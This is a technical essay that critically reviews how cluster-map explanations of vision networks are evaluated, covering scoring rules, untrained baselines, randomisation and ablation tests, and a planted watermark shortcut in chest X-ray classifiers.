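Choosing labels per image more than doubles PiCIE's mIoU without changing its clusters. With labels chosen this way, NAVE's score nearly doubles when blocks 2 and 3 are added to block 4, which Boubekki and colleagues attribute largely to smaller segments. When they did not choose labels per image, adding the shallower blocks lowered the scores, reversing the ranking of the settings.

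Small segments score well under this rule even if they have nothing to do with the image. Suppose a vertical line divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into grass and sky, and the "map" is a 7 × 7 grid of squares. If each square gets its majority label, the squares on the line are mislabelled over an average of 8 pixels, a quarter of their width. The grid therefore labels about 96% of the pixels correctly.

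Researchers who work on superpixels, the small regions that algorithms such as SLIC produce, use the same calculation but treat the result as a ceiling. *SEEDS* (2013) defines achievable segmentation accuracy as

Σₖ maxᵢ |sₖ ∩ gᵢ| / Σᵢ |gᵢ|,

where the sₖ are the superpixels and the gᵢ are the labelled regions. In *Peekaboo* (2018), SLIC reaches 95% with 1,000 superpixels, and a variant that adapts their size to the image needs only 200. Neither uses a neural network, yet both score slightly higher than NAVE's 93.5%, though on other images.

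Boubekki and colleagues also describe their scores as an upper bound. But NAVE scores 42.7 and PiCIE 31.5 under the same rule, and they take this as a sign that NAVE's maps fit the labels better. That inference would be stronger if both methods produced the same number of segments per image. Running SLIC with as many segments as each method produces would show how much of that method's score comes from segment size alone.

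All these rules use the labels, but to very different degrees. One-to-one matching uses them once for the whole dataset, so it can't adapt to a particular photograph. Choosing a box or label for each image uses that image's own annotation to pick its prediction. Many-to-one matching falls between these two, and it is much safer when researchers match clusters to classes on some photographs and compute the score on others.

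### Superpixels and untrained networks

The table shows AP@50% on PASCAL VOC 2007 for NAVE with K = 5 and for SLIC. ViT-S and ViT-B are the Small and Base sizes of the transformer.

| Source of the segments | Outer box | Inner box |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC, no network | 53.3 | 43.1 |
| ViT-S, untrained | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| ViT-S, trained on chest X-rays | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| ViT-S, trained on STL-10 | 53.5 | 44.2 |
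| ViT-S, DINO | 74.3 | 62.7 |
| ViT-S, supervised on ImageNet | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| ViT-B, supervised on ImageNet | 52.8 | 44.1 |

Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the first version of the paper gives SLIC's inner-box score as 42.2 in one place and 43.1 in another.

Boubekki and colleagues' conclusion that SLIC performs as well as an untrained transformer holds on VOC 2007 but not on COCO20K, where SLIC scored 38.5, almost ten points less than the transformer. The transformer's architecture therefore contributes something beyond colour and nearness, at least on some photographs.

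With inner boxes, the transformer trained on ImageNet scores 23.5 points higher than the untrained one, and DINO scores 17.5 points higher. Since the architecture, images and scoring rule are the same, this is good evidence that training changed which patches have similar features, and that the new groups fit labelled objects better. It does not support the claim that the clusters represent individual objects, because in a photograph with one dog, a cluster for the class "dog" scores just as well as a cluster for that particular dog.

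These leads depend on K, since the untrained network does best with three clusters. With the best K for each encoder, DINO's lead shrinks from about 18 points to 10.5, and the ImageNet model's lead falls to 16.1. The smaller figures are fairer, because K = 5 happens to suit the trained encoders.

Judging maps by eye can mislead, because the untrained network has a success rate of 45.2%. The two success rates alone imply that the untrained network also succeeds in at least 20% and at most 66% of the cases where the ImageNet model does. A single photograph in which the ImageNet model's map isolates an object is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the untrained network's map is shown beside it.

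Convolutional networks can locate objects without training. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) added up the feature channels at each location, kept the locations where the sum was above the image's average, and drew a box around them. On ImageNet, an untrained ResNet50 located the object in 48.2% of images, compared with 51.9% for a trained one. A box around the whole image scored 38.8%, because many ImageNet photographs show one large object. On a set of bird photographs, where the whole-image box scored only 19.1%, the untrained network reached 41.8%.

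Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds usually have less texture than objects, and that the network's activation function, which sets negative values to zero, is more likely to output zero in smooth regions. Replacing that function with a sigmoid lowered the untrained network's score on birds to 22.6%. Other functions that suppress negative values but let positive ones grow worked as well as the original or better, which fits this explanation.

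They also tested class activation maps, which weight the features by what the classifier has learned. With these maps, the untrained ResNet50 dropped to 33.8% on ImageNet, against 52.9% for the trained one. A cluster map doesn't use the classifier's learned weights, so it is more likely to look sensible for an untrained network.

The chest X-ray model had learned from medical images, yet it scored 42.8%, slightly below the untrained network. Its features may be useful for X-rays without dividing everyday photographs into labelled objects, so a score near the untrained baseline is not evidence that the encoder learned nothing.

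### The Base model that scored 44.1%

The Base transformer trained on ImageNet scored 24.6 points below the Small one, which is the most surprising result in the table. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the larger model has so many parameters that it learns spurious concepts or divides objects into smaller parts.

The Base model scored higher with fewer clusters: 49.6% with K = 3, 44.1% with K = 5 and 39.8% with K = 7. A model that divides objects into parts should improve in this way, but the improvement is poor evidence that the Base model does so. The untrained Small model, which can't have learned any parts, scored within three points of the Base model at every K, and within one point on COCO20K.

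Supervised Base transformers can contain information about objects, which counts against poor features as a general explanation. Cao and Wu's method located objects in 50.9% of ImageNet images with a trained ViT-B and 40.5% with an untrained one. In the two-dot test of Adeli and colleagues, the last-layer features of a supervised Base transformer did clearly better than guessing. These may not be the same weights that Boubekki and colleagues used, so their Base model could still have poor features.

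K-means may have failed to recover that information. In earlier tests, supervised transformers lost local detail in their last layers, where NAVE takes its features. The features may also vary less along the directions that distinguish objects than along others. This seems the most likely explanation, but it doesn't explain why the Small model did so well with the same layer and algorithm. The two models may also differ in how they were trained, in which case size would not be the cause.

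Further tests could separate these explanations. If a linear probe can tell object patches from background in this model, the features are adequate and the problem is k-means. If the clusters are parts of objects, some union of them should match the whole object. Five clusters have 31 possible unions, so the trained and untrained networks must both be scored on the best match among all 31. The comparison also needs an untrained Base model, since Boubekki and colleagues report an untrained score only for the Small model.

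### Agreement with people is not fidelity

These scores compare a map with regions that people have drawn, so they measure how closely the groups k-means finds in the model's features match human ones. They don't use the model's output, and they don't measure fidelity, which is whether the map correctly describes the model.

A map can be faithful to the model and still score badly. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes and ignores their outlines. A faithful map might put the stripes in the same cluster as a striped awning, and it would lose points for every patch of awning. A high score doesn't show that a map is faithful either, because replacing every cluster map with outlines from SAM, the separate segmentation network, would raise the scores for all encoders, including the untrained one.

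Agreement with human labels is still worth measuring to find out whether a model's groups resemble ours, or whether its features would be useful for segmentation. But using it to choose the settings of an explanation method biases the choice towards whichever layer and K make the model look most human.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of error a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many locations at once.

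Similar results occur with language models. *Dead Salmons* trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the features of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on trained and untrained language models. It recommends making random baselines a routine part of such studies.

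### Randomisation tests

*Dead Salmons* turns the untrained baseline into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. If that number is m, the p-value is

p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/2 with a single untrained network, as in the NAVE table, and 0.048 with twenty. Chance is still unlikely to explain a gap of 23.5 points, since Cao and Wu's scores for untrained transformers varied by only about a point between random starts. A gap of two points would need the full test.

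*Dead Salmons* lists other kinds of randomisation for other questions: resetting a single block, using partly trained networks, and rotating the features at random. Random rotation is useless for cluster maps because it preserves all distances and angles, so k-means would find the same groups.

A related test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for heatmaps in 2018, compares the explanations themselves instead of their scores. As the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes it, the researcher randomises a network's weights, all at once or layer by layer, and measures how much the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also retrained networks on shuffled labels, but this version doesn't apply to encoders such as DINO that learn without labels.

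Some methods still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reset the last three layers of an image classifier, and the maps from one of its own methods hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reset the parts of a vision transformer that represent each class, and the correlation fell from 1 to about 0. Its explanation divides the class score into contributions from parts of the image, so resetting what produces the score was bound to change the explanation.

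A cluster map would fail the test in *Hidden Monotonicity* completely, because resetting layers after the clustered one cannot change the map. That isn't a fault if the map is meant to describe the encoder, but the researcher has to randomise earlier layers instead. Resetting only the clustered layer may also change little, since a transformer layer adds to each token instead of replacing it. If the dog keeps its cluster after that reset, the grouping probably arose in an earlier layer.

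*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports agreement with labelled regions separately from fidelity. To measure fidelity, it resets ten randomly chosen layers and computes one minus the absolute correlation between the heatmaps from before and after the reset. For cluster maps, the same score could use the adjusted Rand index instead of the absolute correlation, which would be meaningless because cluster numbers have no order.

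*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, offers the most useful recent design for cluster maps. It compares the trained model's explanations with those of randomised models, the randomised models' explanations with one another across five random starts, and both kinds of explanation with the input. The trained model's explanations resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other, which suggests that training had changed them.

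For the dog photograph, a researcher could use the adjusted Rand index to compare the trained network's map with the maps of five untrained networks, and the untrained maps with each other. The researcher could also cluster the patches by average colour and compare the result with the other maps. If all these maps agree closely, the trained network's map probably separates the dog, shown in orange, from the grass because brown fur and green grass differ in colour. If the untrained maps agree with the colour map and the trained map does not, training has changed the grouping.

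*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, and this applies to cluster maps too. Resetting the weights changes the features and the model's answers together, so the test can't show whether the answers depended on the clusters.

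## Testing whether the model's output depends on the grouping

A cluster can predict a model's answer well without affecting it. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces, and every dog in the dataset stands on grass. The share of the image covered by the grass cluster would predict the answer "dog" very well, but changing the grass features would not change the answer.

### A forest that beats the network

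Boubekki and colleagues trained a random forest on NAVE's cluster shares. It correctly identified 66.0% of the bird photographs in the CUB200 dataset, compared with 56.8% for the ResNet50 network whose features they had clustered.

This is good evidence that the clusters are informative, but it doesn't show that they explain the network's decisions. The forest was trained to predict the true species labels rather than the network's answers. On at least 9.2% of the photographs, the forest must be right where the network is wrong, so how the forest classifies those photographs can't explain the network's answers. Given only the two accuracies, the forest and the network could agree on anywhere from 22.8% to 90.8% of the photographs.

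The forest also had advantages over the network's classifier. It received information from block 3 directly, while the classifier receives only the average of block 4's features. Boubekki and colleagues also fitted the clusters separately for each species, which requires the species labels.

The forest's lead over the network may also depend on the network being fairly weak. *Post-Hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) used a ResNet34 that reached 79.1% on CUB200. Classifying by cluster counts gave 75.2% with the last block and 52.8% with the last three. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this one chose the species whose clusters covered the most locations instead of training a forest, and used 10 clusters per species instead of 20. But its results show that classifying by clusters doesn't always beat the network the clusters come from.

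### Predicting the network's answers, including its mistakes

A better measure of whether clusters reflect a network's decisions is how well they predict its own outputs. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) clustered the activations of whole images at several layers, which gave each image a path listing its cluster at each layer, such as 2 → 1 → 2 → 4. They then trained a random forest to predict the network's output from this path.

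The test used a network that sorts celebrity portraits into five hair types. The table shows how often the forest gave the same answer as the network.

| Clusters given to the forest | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71 |
| Intermediate layers only | 78 |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81 |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88 |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final layer | about 90 |

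The final layer is the network's output layer, so its clusters are groups of similar outputs. Using them to predict the output is partly circular, and adding more clusters mainly describes the output in finer detail. The 78% from the intermediate layers is therefore more informative about the hidden features.

Agreement with the network also has to be compared with a baseline. The hair network was right on 86% to 90% of the portraits, depending on the data split. Someone who knew nothing about the network but always gave the correct hair type would agree with it equally often. An overall agreement of 90% is at most slightly higher than this baseline.

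Measuring agreement separately on the images the network misclassifies would be much more revealing. If the network classifies a brown-haired woman as blond because of a warm background, a forest that reflects its decisions should make the same mistake. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found some evidence of this by eye. One path contained mostly dark-blond women against warm, earthy backgrounds, but also several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond.

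NAVE's test would be easy to change in the same way. The forest would learn the species that the network predicts instead of the true species, and the researchers would then compare the forest's predictions with the network's on images the network misclassifies.

Even if the forest agreed with the network on every image, that would not settle whether the network uses what the forest measures. In the lawn example, a forest could match every answer by measuring the lawn, although the network uses only the dog's face. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that their paths show statistical correlation, not cause.

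In another experiment, they trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, usually adding a red patch to the cats and a blue patch to the dogs. The paths divided the images almost entirely by patch colour, which shows that the network's features distinguished the colours. The evidence that its answers depended on colour came from changing the input rather than from clustering. When they randomised the patch colours, its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%.

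An answer can also stay the same when the cluster changes. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted the portraits by up to 5% of their width and height, only 80.6% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, but accuracy was still 91.1%. This is evidence that the answer does not depend strictly on the exact cluster, though a move between two clusters that both lead to "blond" would not change the answer anyway.

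### Evidence away from the object

A token's position in the grid doesn't reliably show where its information came from. Fel and colleagues found an example of this when they studied which features of DINOv2 matter for recognising ImageNet classes. They trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features and used their sparse autoencoder to describe each token as a combination of dictionary entries, which they call concepts.

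Because the classifier is linear, the importance of a concept is easy to calculate. If a token is approximately Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the vector for concept j and zⱼ is its activation, its score for class c is approximately

Σⱼ zⱼ (dⱼ · w_c),

where w_c is the classifier's weight vector for the class. The importance of concept j is its average activation times dⱼ · w_c. For example, a concept with an average activation of 0.5 and a dot product of 4 adds 2 to the score on average.

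For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This concept disappeared when the animal was removed from the image, so it was not simply detecting the background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

They checked this by hiding random parts of a photograph and recording the concept's activation, with 8,000 runs for each explanation. For each location, they averaged the activation over the runs in which that location was visible. By this measure, the animal was the most important region, although the concept was active on other patches.

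Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as a logical relation, roughly "this is not the object, but the object is present". A simpler explanation may be enough. Attention can copy information about the animal to background tokens, and the autoencoder, which allows only a few active concepts per token, may use other concepts for the animal itself. The classifier averages all the patch tokens and joins the result to the class token, so it can use information about the rabbit even when that information comes from the grass tokens.

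This makes it risky to infer from a region of a cluster map what evidence the model used. Suppose replacing the features of the lawn cluster lowers the score for "rabbit". The output then depends on the lawn's tokens, but those tokens may contain information about the rabbit. To test whether the model relies on grass, we would have to change the grass in the image, for example by showing the same rabbit on sand. Replacing the rabbit's tokens late in the network may also barely change the score, because other tokens already contain the relevant information.

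*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) reports similar features in CLIP. One feature responded to groups of three, such as three circular objects or two dogs and a person, and to the digit 3 on a ball. It was most active on tokens in seemingly arbitrary places.

They compared two ways of finding the evidence behind such features. They added image patches to a blank canvas one at a time and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Activation generally recovered faster when they ordered the patches by their calculated contribution to the feature than when they ordered them by where the feature was active. Features that fire away from their evidence were rare in early layers and common in later ones, so this mismatch is likely to be worst in last-layer cluster maps.

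### Scrambling the same-object signal

Li and colleagues changed the tokens directly by shuffling their binding vectors among the patches of an image. A token's binding vector is the token multiplied by W, the weight matrix of their same-object probe, and it contains the information that the probe uses from that token. They shuffled the vectors at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe was most accurate.

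In a second experiment, they used the true object outlines to make the binding vectors within each object more alike. For patch i, the new vector was

b̃ᵢ = (1 − α) b̄ + α bᵢ,

where b̄ is the average binding vector of the object containing the patch. With α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 0 every patch of an object gets the same binding vector.

The table shows the effects on semantic segmentation, which labels each patch with a class, and instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects. The last column is DINO's training loss, where lower is better.

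| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic mIoU | Instance mIoU | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Shuffling all the binding vectors lowered the instance score by about 20% and the semantic score by about 11%. If these vectors contain information about objects, we would expect the instance score to fall more, because that task requires separating objects.

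Li and colleagues retrained the segmentation heads after each change, so the segmentation scores measure how much a new head can learn from the altered features, not whether an existing model relied on the signal. The DINO loss is better evidence because they computed it with the pretrained network as both student and teacher. Its 9% rise reflects a change in the network's own output.

The main weakness is the lack of a control. Shuffling any component of the same size might raise the loss, because each token would then combine parts from different patches. Li and colleagues could test this by shuffling a randomly chosen component that changes the tokens by the same amount. The probe's component may also contain class and position information, and shuffling that would raise the loss for reasons unrelated to object grouping.

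The improvement from adding true groupings is even weaker evidence, because averaging vectors within the true outlines puts the correct answer into the features. If the binding vectors were random noise, averaging them would still give all patches of one object a common vector that a new head could learn to detect. Using the full average also made semantic segmentation slightly worse than leaving the features unchanged.

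Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on later tasks. They also acknowledge that they assumed the probe cleanly separates binding from other features, and that they tested only segmentation tasks.

They do suggest that the network uses the signal to direct attention, because attention weights correlated with the probe's scores in middle layers. But the two correlations they highlight were 0.16 and 0.20, so the scores account for at most about 4% of the variation in attention. Nearby patches may also score highly on both measures because they are close together.

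### An ablation test for cluster maps

A user who wants to know whether a model's output depends on a cluster can replace the cluster's tokens and run the rest of the network. There are two useful replacements, the cluster's centroid and the average token over a whole dataset. Let xᵢ be a token in the cluster, c the centroid and μ the dataset mean. Then

xᵢ = μ + (c − μ) + (xᵢ − c).

Replacing each token in a cluster with the cluster's centroid, c, removes only the differences among those tokens. Replacing them with the dataset mean, μ, also removes c − μ, which is what the cluster's tokens have in common compared with the average token. If the centroid leaves the answer unchanged but the dataset mean changes it, the output depends on what the tokens share and hardly at all on their differences. This result would most support using the cluster as a summary of what the model relies on.

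For the photograph of the dog on the lawn, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose the layer and K before seeing any results, cluster the patch tokens, and select the dog's cluster.
2. Record the model's score for "dog" before the softmax. A probability can stay near 1 even while the score behind it falls a long way.
3. Replace the cluster's tokens with their centroid, run the remaining layers, and record the new score. The centroid has to be the mean of the original tokens, even if k-means used tokens scaled to length one.
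4. Repeat this with the dataset mean, preferably computed separately for each grid position so that the tokens keep their positional information.
5. Make the same replacements in at least 19 control regions with the same area and shape elsewhere in the image.
6. Repeat the test at other layers and on many photographs.

Suppose the original score is 12. Replacing the dog's tokens with the centroid lowers it to 11, and replacing them with the dataset mean lowers it to 5. Replacing the control regions with the dataset mean never lowers it below 9. The dog's tokens then matter more than those of any comparable region. With 19 controls, the formula for randomisation tests gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

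The control regions need the same shape because a network can often recover missing content from nearby patches, and fifty scattered patches have many more intact neighbours than a solid block of fifty. Moving or mirroring the dog's outline preserves its shape, but the new region may overlap the dog. If the dog fills most of the image, there may be no fair control.

The size of the change also affects the output. The dog's tokens may be further from the dataset mean than the lawn's, so replacing them with the mean would change them more. It helps to report the average distance between the original and replacement tokens, and to include some controls with equally large changes.

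#### Which layers can give a meaningful result

At some layers, the outcome is certain in advance. Boubekki and Clemmensen show that if a CNN averages its last features over all locations and then applies a linear classifier, the class score is simply the average of the scores at each location:

s = (1/R) Σᵣ hᵣ · w.

Here R is the number of locations, hᵣ is the feature vector at location r, and w is the weight vector for the class. Replacing each vector in a cluster with the cluster's centroid doesn't change their sum, so s stays the same however poor the clusters are. In a transformer whose classifier uses only the class token, replacing patch tokens after the last layer has no effect either. In both cases, the test has to replace features at earlier layers.

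When comparing layers, it is best to replace the same patches at every layer. If replacing the dog's tokens has a large effect at layer 4 and little effect at layer 11, other tokens probably hold the necessary information by layer 11. A small effect at every layer suggests that the model doesn't need those tokens, but it could also have a backup of the same information elsewhere.

#### A region can matter without a grouping

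Finding that the dog's tokens affect the output doesn't show that the model groups them. The averaging classifier adds up a separate score from each location, so removing the dog could lower the total a lot even though this final step never compares patches with each other.

One way to test for grouping is to replace the front half of the dog, then the back half, then both. If the score falls by 3, 3 and 6, the effects add up and there is no sign that the model combines the halves. If it falls by 5, 5 and 6, losing one half lowers the score almost as much as losing both, which suggests that the model needs them together. Any two regions can interact to some extent in a non-linear network, so the test also needs a comparison with pairs of regions that have the same sizes and spacing but come from different clusters.

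#### An example with sparse concepts

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) provide a good template for this kind of test, although they replaced concepts instead of regions. They trained sparse features to imitate the small networks inside a transformer's layers. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they took the ten concepts with the strongest connections to the class and set their activations to the average. The table shows the resulting classification accuracy.

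| Model | Intact | Ten most strongly connected concepts | Ten chosen by co-activation alone | Ten random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.66 − 0.04 = 0.62 | 0.66 |

In the supervised transformer, the concepts chosen by co-activation lowered accuracy to 0.62, which is 0.04 below the result for random concepts. The strongly connected concepts had a much larger effect in all three models, so the connections identify something that the output depends on. The random control raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so a change of that size is not meaningful by itself.

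However, random concepts are probably too easy a comparison. Only about 35 of the dictionary's 6,144 concepts are active at a time, so most random choices would have been inactive in a given image. Concepts that are often active alongside the class's concepts are a harder control, and the selected concepts still did more damage.

Chen and colleagues also use two scores that would suit cluster maps. Let m be the class score, G the intact network, ∅ the network with everything replaced by averages, and C the network with everything except the chosen concepts replaced. Their faithfulness score is

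(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Their completeness score applies the same formula after replacing only the chosen concepts, and a lower value is better. Suppose the "dog" score is 10 for the intact network and 2 with all tokens replaced. If keeping only the dog's cluster gives 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. If replacing only that cluster gives 4, completeness is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. The dog's tokens are nearly enough to produce the answer, and little of the score remains without them.

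### Why masking pixels is a poor substitute

Painting the dog grey is easier than replacing its tokens, but it gives the model an image unlike its training images. The score may fall because the dog is gone or because the model responds unpredictably to a large grey shape. Masking can also add false evidence through the shape's sharp edges, and leave real evidence if the outline still looks like a dog.

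Boubekki and colleagues raise this concern about methods that put masked patches through an encoder. In their classification test, a forest using concepts from one such method, CONE-SHAP, scored 1.1% on the 200 bird species (guessing would give 0.5%) and 10.4% on the ten classes of STL-10 (guessing would give 10%). They suggest that the unfamiliar inputs could explain this failure, but did not test this separately.

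MAE is a partial exception, because its encoder learned from images with missing patches, though not from images with patches painted grey.

Replacing tokens avoids creating artificial edges in the early layers, but it can produce unfamiliar features. If real tokens lie on a curved cloud, their mean may fall outside it. A useful check is to replace the dog's tokens with real ones from the same grid positions in other photographs, which have realistic values but don't fit their new surroundings. A conclusion that holds for the centroid, the dataset mean and these real tokens is much safer than one that depends on a single replacement.

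The random masking behind the "Elsewhere" result has the same weakness. Comparing photographs of one scene with and without the rabbit would be a cleaner test.

### Giving each cluster an importance score

Researchers have also tried to measure how much each cluster contributes to the model's output. ACE, from 2019, cuts images into segments with SLIC, runs each segment through the encoder and clusters the resulting features. It then measures how the class score changes when the features move in a concept's direction. Boubekki and Clemmensen object that SLIC chooses the segments without using the encoder, so ACE explains regions of the image more than the model's concepts. The isolated segments are also unlike the images the encoder was trained on.

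CRAFT (2023) approximates the features as sums of concepts, using no negative values, instead of clustering them. It then estimates how much of the variation in the model's output comes from each concept.

Fel and colleagues describe ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders as versions of the same approximation, A ≈ ZD. The rows of A are feature vectors, the rows of D are concepts, and Z says how much of each concept to use. In k-means, each row of Z contains a single 1 and the rows of D are centroids. Their importance formula then becomes

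importance of cluster k = (share of locations in cluster k) × (centroid of k · w).

For a CNN that averages its last features before a linear classifier, the clusters' contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from any constant term. Each cluster contributes its centroid's score multiplied by the fraction of locations it covers. Suppose the last layer has 49 locations. The dog's cluster covers 15 of them and its centroid scores 8, while the lawn's cluster covers 34 and its centroid scores 1. The dog contributes 8 × 15/49 = 2.45, and the lawn contributes 1 × 34/49 = 0.69.

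Fel and colleagues cite a proof that this measure is the best possible under standard deletion and insertion tests when the output is linear in the concepts. That guarantee does not extend to clusters from earlier layers, because the rest of the network after them is non-linear. Even when the contribution of the lawn's features is computed exactly, it may reflect information about the dog.

Boubekki and Clemmensen calculate a similar score for each location and average it within each cluster. To get a finer map, they enlarge the map of scores and average it within clusters that also use features from shallower blocks. The finer borders therefore come partly from features that the classifier doesn't receive directly. Their experiments measure classification accuracy and how well the centroids match the data, but not whether removing a high-scoring cluster changes the model's answer.

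In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tracked how important each cluster was during training. They grouped a ResNet50's final features into 32 clusters and averaged a Grad-CAM heatmap within each cluster at successive checkpoints. They then used regression to relate changes in these averages to changes in the network's confidence. In one example, a cluster for the centre-right part of a handwritten digit helped separate 7 from 2.

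This analysis shows which clusters became more prominent as the network became more confident, but some correlation is likely because the heatmap and the confidence both come from the same output. The researchers say they assign responsibility for the model's behaviour, not causality. They also altered training images containing ambiguous clusters and fine-tuned the network on them. Afterwards, the network mixed up the two most easily confused classes on about 5 fewer images of handwritten digits and 23 fewer from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The improvement suggests that the clusters help find difficult images, but it isn't evidence that the original network used them.

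Kim and colleagues tested how concepts in one layer affect those in the next. They used k-means centroids as concepts for a ResNet50, partly because each centroid is an average of real features. They described each feature vector as a weighted combination of a few centroids instead of assigning it to one.

At six of the eight layers compared, this method reconstructed the features more accurately than a sparse autoencoder. But the autoencoder's relative error at those layers was between 1.25 and 1.90, which is worse than the error of 1 from replacing every feature with zero. These autoencoders had clearly failed to describe the features, so the comparison is little evidence of how well-trained ones would perform.

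To measure importance, Kim and colleagues tried several attribution methods, which estimate how much each earlier concept contributes to a later one. They removed the earlier concepts in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly the later concept weakened. They also added the concepts back in the same order. Integrated gradients worked best in both tests, over 100 ImageNet photographs. This method gradually scales the features up from zero and adds up the later concept's sensitivity to each earlier concept along the way.

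Adding only the helpful concepts sometimes made the later concept stronger than it was in the full reconstruction, which means other concepts had been suppressing it. A cluster can therefore matter by lowering a score as well as raising it, and a test that measures only drops in the score would miss this.

These are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between clusters and outputs. But they measure the effect on a later concept instead of the network's final output. They also start from reconstructed features, whose relative error was between 0.37 and 0.69. Changing the original features and recording the class score could address both problems.

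## A planted watermark in chest X-rays: one experiment read in two ways

A network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays can learn to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being part of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists laterality markings (letters that show left and right) and chest drains among the features that have misled such networks. Boubekki and colleagues planted a shortcut and used NAVE to look for its effects, but two versions of their paper describe the resulting maps differently.

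### Four networks and a black box

Boubekki and colleagues trained ResNet50s to detect pneumonia in X-rays from a single hospital. They also made a copy of the dataset and added a small black box, the watermark, at a random position in every image without pneumonia. A network trained on this copy could classify every training image correctly just by checking for the box.

They trained on each dataset with and without augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, for example to their colour or orientation. For each of the four networks, they fitted k-means with K = 10 to the last two blocks' features from 200 images. They then mapped two negative X-rays, each with and without the box. The box was near the liver in one X-ray and over the right lung in the other.

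The table summarises the maps as the first version of the paper, from November 2024, describes them.

| Training images | Augmentation | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Lungs stand out, divided into upper and lower parts. The box changes the map clearly over the lung but not near the liver. |
| Original | No | Less detail. The box changes the map slightly over the lung but not near the liver. |
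| With box | Yes | The box has little effect on the map. |
| With box | No | The box stands out, but hardly any organs do, apart from part of the abdomen. |

The clusters that captured the box were far larger than the box. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that a shortcut "saturates" the map around it.

Some of this enlargement comes from the grid. If the X-rays were 224 pixels wide, a ResNet50 with a dilated last block would give a 14 × 14 grid in which each location represents a 16-pixel square. A box 20 pixels wide overlaps at least four locations, so a cluster that covers the whole box is at least 2.6 times its area. The network's filters also spread the box's influence. In PyTorch's standard dilated ResNet50, the last block alone carries information up to five locations in each direction, so a box near the centre could affect 144 of the 196 locations.

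A large cluster could therefore appear even if the network never learned to use the box. The comparison with the networks trained on the original images is better evidence that it did. Those networks have the same architecture, so the box's influence spreads equally far in them, yet the box near the liver left their maps unchanged.

Boubekki and colleagues were surprised that the box had so little effect on the network trained with both the box and augmentation. One possible reason is random cropping, a common form of augmentation. A crop that keeps half of the image's area misses a small, randomly placed box about half the time. The box would then be absent from many negative training images, and the network would have to learn something about the lungs as well.

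### The two readings

The first version says that the network trained with the box and without augmentation seems to detect no organs except the part of the abdomen below the lungs. The current version describes the rest of the image as "not much affected" and the lungs as "largely intact", though it still calls the maps "degenerate".

Both versions use 200 images, K = 10 and the last two blocks, but they scale the blocks with different formulas, which could change the clusters. According to the current appendix, scaling matters less for these two blocks because they have the same number of channels. In a standard ResNet50, however, they have 1,024 and 2,048 channels, and dilation changes the grid but not the channel counts. The current formula therefore gives the last block about a quarter of the previous block's weight in squared distances.

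Even so, the new formula probably doesn't explain the new reading. In the earlier test on VOC 2007 photographs, switching off scaling, normalisation or both for the same two blocks changed AP@50% by at most 0.1 points. X-rays might be more sensitive, but going from maps that show hardly any organs to maps that show largely intact lungs would be a much bigger effect. It seems more likely that the researchers judged similar maps differently. They made both readings by eye, without measuring how well the maps separate the lungs.

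### Missing from the map or missing from the features

On the first reading, the encoder doesn't detect the organs that are missing from the map. But k-means may have merged the lungs with their surroundings because the box took up some of the clusters.

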